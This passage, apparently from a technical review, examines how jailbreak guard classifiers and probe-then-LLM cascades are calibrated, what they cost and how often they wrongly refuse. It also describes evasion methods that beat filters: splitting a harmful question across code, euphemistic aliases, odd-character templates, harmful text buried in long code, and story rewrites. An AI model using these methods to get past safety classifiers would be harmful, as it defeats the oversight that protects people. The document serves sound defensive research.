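Stricter targets also need more calibration data. A threshold that stops all n calibration attacks can guarantee a stop rate of at most n/(n + 1). A joint condition with an overall target of 90% therefore needs at least 19 attack conversations for two detectors and 49 for five. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by stopping every conversation.

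The researchers also tried setting one threshold on the sum of the two scores, which produced most of their best results.

### Results at 5% false refusals

The tests used human-written jailbreaks from the dataset of Li, Han and colleagues, with new replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attacks by one language model on another using 13 known multi-turn strategies. For each source, the chatbot either behaved normally or had instructions to comply. The table gives attack success rates when the guard wrongly stops 5% of harmless conversations. The researchers chose the classifier and rule for each row on separate validation data. The last column gives the share of attacks that the calibration guarantees the guard will stop at that setting.

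| Attacks and chatbot | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard | Rule chosen | Guaranteed share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% | Sum | 44.5% |
| Human-written, normal | 31.4% | 19.8% | All fire | 57.5% |
| Gemini-generated, compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% | Sum | 85.5% |
| Gemini-generated, normal | 9.6% | 10.1% | Any fires | 73.5% |
| GPT-generated, compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% | Sum | 97.0% |
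| GPT-generated, normal | 5.8% | 3.8% | Sum | 95.0% |

The guarantee is weak for human-written attacks on a compliant chatbot, where it matters most. Limiting false refusals to 5% leaves a guarantee of only 44.5%, and nearly half the attacks succeed. Allowing 12.4% false refusals cuts the attack success rate to 23.6%. An operator can fix one error rate by calibration, but the other then depends on the quality of the scores.

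The gains are also uncertain because the tests are small. The human-written test has 89 attacks, so the drop from 56.2% to 47.2% is a difference of eight attacks, and each rate has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. On the Gemini-generated attacks with a compliant chatbot, the difference is one attack out of 208. A false refusal rate of 5% on 89 harmless conversations means about four errors, and the true rate could be around 10%.

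Adding the distance score to a classifier had mixed results. In the first row, it lowered WildGuard's attack success rate from 62.9% to 47.2% but slightly raised the rate for Qwen3Guard, the best single classifier there, from 56.2% to 57.3%. Part of WildGuard's gain could have come from differences in writing style between the two models that wrote the replies. The distance score used only the replies in this test, and Gemini wrote those in the attack conversations, while ChatGPT wrote those in the harmless ones, which came from WildChat.

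Neither "any" nor "all" has a clear advantage. Each was the best choice in one row of the table, and in the row where "any" did best on the validation data, it did slightly worse on the test data than the best single classifier.

### Small calibration sets and new attacks

The guarantee held in tests with 15, 30, 45 and 60 calibration conversations drawn from the Gemini-generated attacks. With 60, the results were very close to those with all 416. Across 200 repeated draws at each size, the results varied less as the sets grew, and most of the improvement came with the first increases in size. A company with only a few dozen red-team conversations can therefore still calibrate a guard, though not to a very demanding target. Fifteen conversations can support a guarantee of at most 93.75%, and a 99.9% guarantee would require 999.

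The thresholds were less reliable when the type of attack changed. The researchers calibrated on ten of the 13 strategies and tested on the other three (Crescendo, ActorAttack and Foot in the Door), which all escalate gradually. The share of attacks stopped still met the target with most classifiers and settings, but fell short in some cases, for example with Llama Prompt Guard 2. Since new jailbreak methods keep appearing, an operator should expect the miss rate to drift above its target between calibrations. *Conf-Guard* leaves corrections for such changes to future work.

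### Thresholds that fail on real users

Harmless traffic can also differ from the calibration data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, would raise a false alarm. They then applied these thresholds to real users' prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat. They tested five detectors on four chat models. Four detectors read a model's internal activity, and the fifth measures perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to a language model.

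The false positive rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2% on ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the results were higher.

The threshold ended up too low because the curated prompts scored lower than real ones. MTK and one other detector had also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which probably widened the gap. The small sample wasn't the main cause, since MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms. Removing prompts with obvious jailbreak phrases from WildChat also made little difference.

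Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, at the cost of many missed attacks. These are the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak:

| Detector | False positives, curated threshold | Attacks caught | False positives, real-user threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
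| Simple classifier on internal activity | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

Much of MTK's apparent accuracy came from a threshold that would be impractical for real traffic. Even 5% is far above the refusal rates that companies report in production. With a limit of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model, and MTK caught 12.5% on Llama-2.

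The averages also hide poor results on some attacks. One kind of jailbreak, SAA, adds a fixed template and a string of odd characters to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK ranked these prompts well above harmless ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.918, but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% limit because nearly all scored just below the threshold. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Because the scores are so close together, a small calibration error can determine whether a filter stops a whole family of attacks.

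A second detector with its own threshold could close such a gap. Perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% limit, because the odd characters are improbable, but it was poor at detecting most other attacks. An override rule combining it with MTK would catch those SAA prompts and add at most one percentage point of false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues call perplexity a complementary signal but did not test a combined rule.

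Updating MTK to catch one kind of attack, SAA, made it worse on average at catching the others. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of these with SAA-style prompts, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Operators therefore have to reset a classifier's thresholds and recheck every kind of attack after any update.

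All of these tests used single prompts and published attacks, and most commercial guard models don't read another model's internal activity. The problem with curated calibration data arises more generally, whenever ordinary prompts score differently from test prompts.

### Two limits on false alarms

Monitoring whether attacks still resemble those in the calibration data is another way to keep thresholds valid. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built Persist-3 for this purpose in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. It reads a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when they seem to come from no known source. A source is an attack method used on a particular model.

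For each known source, the monitor measures how unusual the last ten prompts would be if they came from that source. It raises an alarm when the mismatch for even the best-fitting source reaches a threshold for three prompts in a row, which makes the rule a joint condition across all known sources. An override rule would be useless here because prompts from one known source nearly always look unusual for another.

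The researchers chose the lowest threshold that met two limits on validation data: at most 1% of streams from a single known source could raise an alarm, and at most 5% of streams that switched from one known source to another. The second limit is necessary because a window that contains prompts from both sources may fit neither. The threshold met both limits on the test streams, where none of the 1,835 single-source streams and 0.6% of the switching streams raised an alarm. The monitor detected 45.8% of new sources.

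In a version of the test with shorter streams and slightly looser limits, the false-alarm limit for switching streams determined the threshold. On the validation data, 4.98% of switching streams raised an alarm, against a limit of about 5.2%, while only 0.5% of single-source streams did, against a limit of about 3.1%. An operator who had checked only single-source streams would have chosen a lower threshold and found the extra false alarms on switching streams later.

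Requiring three prompts in a row to cross the threshold removes brief false alarms, which allows a lower threshold under the same limits. Detection of new sources was 20.7% when the rule required one crossing and 46.7% when it required three.

Qian and colleagues also tried CUSUM, the running total used in SafeDream. Its threshold met both limits on short validation streams, but it raised an alarm on 99.1% of the longer switching streams in the test because the total had more time to build up. When the researchers made the validation streams as long as the test streams, the new threshold was so high that CUSUM detected no new sources. A running total calibrated on eight-turn conversations could fail the same way on a user who chats for an hour.

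The researchers point out that meeting a limit on validation data does not guarantee the same rate later. The monitor also assumes that every prompt in its stream is an attack. In practice, an operator would first need another classifier to pick out the attacks, and that classifier is most likely to miss the new attacks that most need detecting.

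## Evidence from deployed systems: false alarms, cost and upkeep

Companies that run chatbots can measure false alarms on their own traffic, while outside researchers must rely on public chat collections. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google each described a cascade developed for use with live chatbots. Both cascades start with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity, and then use a language model to check suspicious cases. Both stages of each cascade screen for the same kind of harm, so the results are relevant to combining scores in general but provide little evidence about adding an adversarial-intent score.

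### Anthropic's first version

Anthropic's earlier design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), was an override rule with two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, the other scored the chatbot's reply as it was generated, and either could trigger a block. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The forbidden ones concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

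On a sample of red-team prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time without classifiers, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. Red teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of the system without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for normal use.

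A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, a net increase of about 19. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. With the broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. No red teamers attacked the improved classifiers directly, so the 3,000 hours of red teaming tested a different system from the one that raised refusals by 0.38 points.

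Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms: 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn chats from WildChat, 5% on its single-turn chats, and 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench.

### Why the newer classifier reads the exchange

Each of the two classifiers checked only half of the exchange, and attackers exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the chatbot to reassemble it. Others told the chatbot to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless without the prompt.

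Such disguises also make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the chatbot's abilities less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then uses the prompt as context to score the reply in batches as the chatbot writes it, so it can stop a reply partway through. TurnGate also judges replies in context, but only after the draft is complete.

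### The production rule step by step

Running a language model on every exchange is expensive, so the final system uses one only when a probe finds something suspicious. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it works as follows:

1. The probe reads the chatbot's internal activity at each token and computes a weighted sum, z_p. A moving average smooths this score so that one odd token can't trigger a flag.
2. If z_p passes a threshold, τ₁, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
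3. The larger classifier produces its own score, z_c, and the system computes z = 0.55·z_p + 0.45·z_c.
4. If z reaches a second threshold, τ₂, the system blocks the exchange.

Both scores are log-odds, so zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. The complete condition for a block is

z_p ≥ τ₁ and 0.55·z_p + 0.45·z_c ≥ τ₂

which is a joint condition with a weighted sum as its second part. Cunningham and colleagues publish the weights but not the thresholds. Suppose that τ₁ is −1 and τ₂ is 1. An exchange with a z_p of 0.5 and a z_c of 2 gets a final score of 1.175, and the system blocks it. If z_c is −2 instead, the final score is −0.625 and the exchange passes. An exchange with a z_p of −1.5 also passes, however high z_c would have been, because the larger classifier never reads it.

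Cunningham and colleagues tested the average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, with every option set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The average stopped more attacks than either classifier alone, and more than a pair of language-model classifiers, which costs more to run. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' scores did with each other, so the probe probably made different mistakes.

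This is better evidence for combining scores than most of the earlier tests provide, because every option had the same refusal rate. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they used for the comparison, which could make the result look better than it is, but equal weights worked almost as well.

### Refusals, cost and red-teaming

The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

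| System | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then averaged score | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper's abstract reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, and its text contrasts this with 0.38% for the 2025 version. The table's 0.073% is a fairer baseline because it comes from the researchers' own rebuild of the older design. Against that baseline, the refusal rate fell by about a third, though the final system refused slightly more often than the two versions before it.

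The 0.05% refusal rate comes from live traffic that the system scored in a shadow deployment in December 2025. It is a rate per query, so the share of conversations with a refusal is probably higher. It is also an average, and rates differ between users. In the recorded tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

The researchers set the language-model classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public chat dataset, but the first three systems refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of production traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite problem, as thresholds set on curated prompts produced too many false alarms on real chats. An operator can't assume that rates in production will be lower than rates on test data, or that they will be higher.

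The cost figures are easier to verify. In the cascade of two language models, the smaller model processes all traffic at about a third of the larger one's cost, and the larger model checks about 10% of traffic. Together they cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the larger model would cost on all traffic, and the smaller one accounts for 77% of that. Replacing the smaller model with a probe removes most of this cost because the chatbot has already computed the probe's inputs. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger model, the total falls to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving over the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues report. On recorded exchanges they estimated a hundredfold saving over the larger model alone, but the production figures imply about eighteenfold.

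The red-teaming results are less certain. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but testers found only one in it, compared with 13 in the oldest system over three and a half times as many attempts. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. Four of the eight target questions and the reward scheme also changed between the second and third systems.

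Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They found none for the cascade of two language models either, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools, so whether a universal jailbreak is found depends partly on who is testing.

### Google's two thresholds

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade for requests that would help with cyberattacks. Its rule has an uncertain band with two thresholds on the probe's score s:

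| Probe score | Result |
|---|---|
| s ≤ τ₁ | Harmless |
| τ₁ < s < τ₂ | A language model decides |
| s ≥ τ₂ | Harmful |

A high probe score alone can trigger a flag here, whereas Anthropic's system always runs the larger classifier first. Inside the band, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's score rather than being averaged with it.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, it counts for about 100 times as much.

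The best pair of thresholds is fairly easy to find because each can move without affecting the other's cases. The researchers sort the examples by probe score and start with every case inside the band. Raising τ₁ lets the probe clear the lowest-scoring cases, and lowering τ₂ lets it flag the highest-scoring ones. Each move saves calls to the language model and changes the error by a known amount. The method first makes the moves that add the least error per call saved, and it randomly mixes neighbouring settings where that gives a better balance between error and calls.

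Using the probe and sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either model alone. Sending more cases raised the error again, because Flash then replaced correct answers from the probe with wrong ones. The paper also reports a cascade that outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. That result probably comes from a different setting, since sending 8% of cases to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless the inputs sent were unusually short.

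These results are more encouraging than those for alias3-micro, where a band did no better than a lower threshold. But the error bars of most settings overlap, so the improvement may be small or absent. The probe alone was also among the best options for its cost. Its weighted error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. (The paper's text says that a related probe outperformed all the language models, but its main results give lower errors for Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

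### Errors on long and multi-turn inputs

The choice of probe mattered most on inputs that differed from the training data. The figures below are error rates on separate test sets, not on production traffic:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
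| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |

A probe that averages its score over all tokens missed nearly every long attack. Researchers had hidden short harmful requests in large amounts of code, sometimes close to a million tokens, so the harmful tokens had little effect on the average.

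Taking the highest moving average solved that problem but flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. A longer text gives the score more chances to peak, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones. The selected probe takes the highest weighted average across ten-token windows, which gave a better balance.

Even so, it missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, roughly twice as many as Flash. This may be because only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. The false alarm rates for harmless conversations are imprecise. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 61 conversations, in which 11.5% would be seven false alarms.

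Disguised attacks were even harder to detect. The selected probe missed 42.5% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt. They say their findings informed the misuse probes now in Gemini, but their test results don't show how often those probes flag ordinary users.

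### What companies disclose about current systems

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a similar cascade for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a trained language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block. The description doesn't include threshold values. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, so after a false alarm the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

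When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes trigger on harmless requests. According to the September card, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber abilities. The right threshold therefore depends on what the chatbot could do for an attacker as well as on the classifier.

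Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of GPT-5's safeguards, in which a fast classifier first determined only whether content was related to biology. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that GPT-5.6 has a similar filter for biology and cybersecurity, followed by a model trained to reason about safety. In effect, content must be both on a covered subject and harmful to be flagged, so a harmless biology question should pass the second check.

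According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. Other automated systems check for unsafe patterns across conversations. In its September account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI lists model refusals, real-time classifiers and offline detection as separate layers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes something close to a harm threshold that falls as suspicion rises. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests, including some with legitimate uses, from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The chatbot itself makes this adjustment based on the user, so it isn't a rule that compares two classifier scores. The card's jailbreak tests leave out the production classifiers, so they don't show how well the complete system detects attacks.

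Developers who build on OpenAI's models can set their own thresholds. OpenAI's moderation guide describes a free classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 harm categories, and an overall flag. None of the categories covers jailbreaks, so a developer who wants a rule that requires both adversarial intent and harm needs another classifier to detect intent. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The guide doesn't include recommended thresholds or the thresholds behind the overall flag. In its example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, which one application might block and another might allow.

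### The cost of running a complex rule

A second check adds little to the average delay, but some users have to wait much longer. If 5.5% of exchanges need a check that takes 400 milliseconds (an invented figure), the average delay rises by 22 milliseconds, but users in those exchanges wait the full 400. NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI's system pauses the reply during such a check. Developers can also request OpenAI's moderation scores with a streamed reply, but the scores arrive only after the model has finished writing, so developers have to either hold back the whole reply or show text before the scores arrive.

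The computing cost depends on the share of cases the first stage sends on. Because a probe costs almost nothing to run, doubling that share from 5.5% to 11% would nearly double the cost of Anthropic's cascade. A wave of attacks could cause such an increase, as could a news event that prompts many harmless questions about a dangerous subject.

Anthropic's probe reads the internal activity of one chatbot model, so replacing that model requires a new probe, even if the Haiku classifier stays the same. The operator then has to recheck both thresholds and the weights, which takes thousands of new harmless cases. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that policies based on its scores may need recalibration.

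Stages can also interact, because the rest of Anthropic's system can catch only the attacks that the probe sends on. If the probe sends on 95% of attacks and the next stage blocks 95% of those, the system stops only about 90%. The probe's score also counts towards the final average, so changing the probe affects both which exchanges are sent on and their final scores. With the invented thresholds used above, an exchange with a z_p of 0 and a z_c of 1.5 gets a final score of 0.675 and passes. If a new probe scores everything one point higher, the same exchange gets 1.225 and the system blocks it, although the larger classifier's score hasn't changed.

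Software errors are also more likely in a system with more parts. In the 2025 red-teaming, a bug let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Investigators at first mistook the result for a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues now recommend testing the whole system, because such errors can be as useful to an attacker as a weak classifier.

A flag can be difficult to explain to the person affected. An override rule at least shows which condition caused the flag. With Anthropic's rule, the operator can look up both scores, but the probe's score combines activity from every layer of the chatbot and doesn't identify the words that raised it.

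### Changing one tier at a time

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that an operator can inspect, test and replace each tier separately. Sharma and colleagues could measure what the output classifier added because they could switch it off. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the smaller language model with a probe and kept Haiku 4.5 as the basis for the larger classifier. This substitution, which a single large classifier would not have allowed, cut costs by a factor of eight.

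A developer can also change only part of a policy. Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 help users find vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly benefits defenders, but to keep blocking the same work on compiled programs, which attackers do more often. Anthropic doesn't say in the system card whether this change required new thresholds, retraining or both.

Tiers can still depend on each other even if one can be replaced separately. Refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% when the probe and the averaged score were added, and it is unclear how much each contributed. The case for maintaining tiers separately is stronger for override rules, whose conditions work separately, than for rules that average scores or pass cases from one stage to the next. After changing one stage of a cascade, the operator still has to test the whole cascade.

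### What company reports can and cannot show

Companies can collect evidence that outside researchers can't. Anthropic, for example, can report how many live queries its system refuses and how much each version costs to run. It can also pay up to $35,000 for a successful attack, which attracts more determined red teamers than most academic tests do.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes any real attacks that the system stopped, so it is not a false positive rate. The overall false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, but calculating the precision requires knowing how many of the flagged queries were harmful. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught them all, one flag in five would be correct.

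Operators learn even less about missed attacks from production traffic, because the classifier doesn't flag a successful attack. Red-teaming provides some of this information, but only for the attackers who take part and the questions they are given. Anthropic's tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's main tests cover cyberattacks. Harassment or self-harm may be much harder to separate from ordinary conversation, so an operator can't expect a refusal rate of 0.05% for those topics.

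Company researchers also choose which comparisons to publish, and outsiders can't repeat them without the traffic, the classifiers and the thresholds. Companies have a reasonable motive for keeping thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could write prompts that score just below them. A company could still let independent reviewers label a sample of flagged and unflagged exchanges without revealing any threshold. But if one unflagged exchange in 10,000 contained an attack, the reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged exchanges for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
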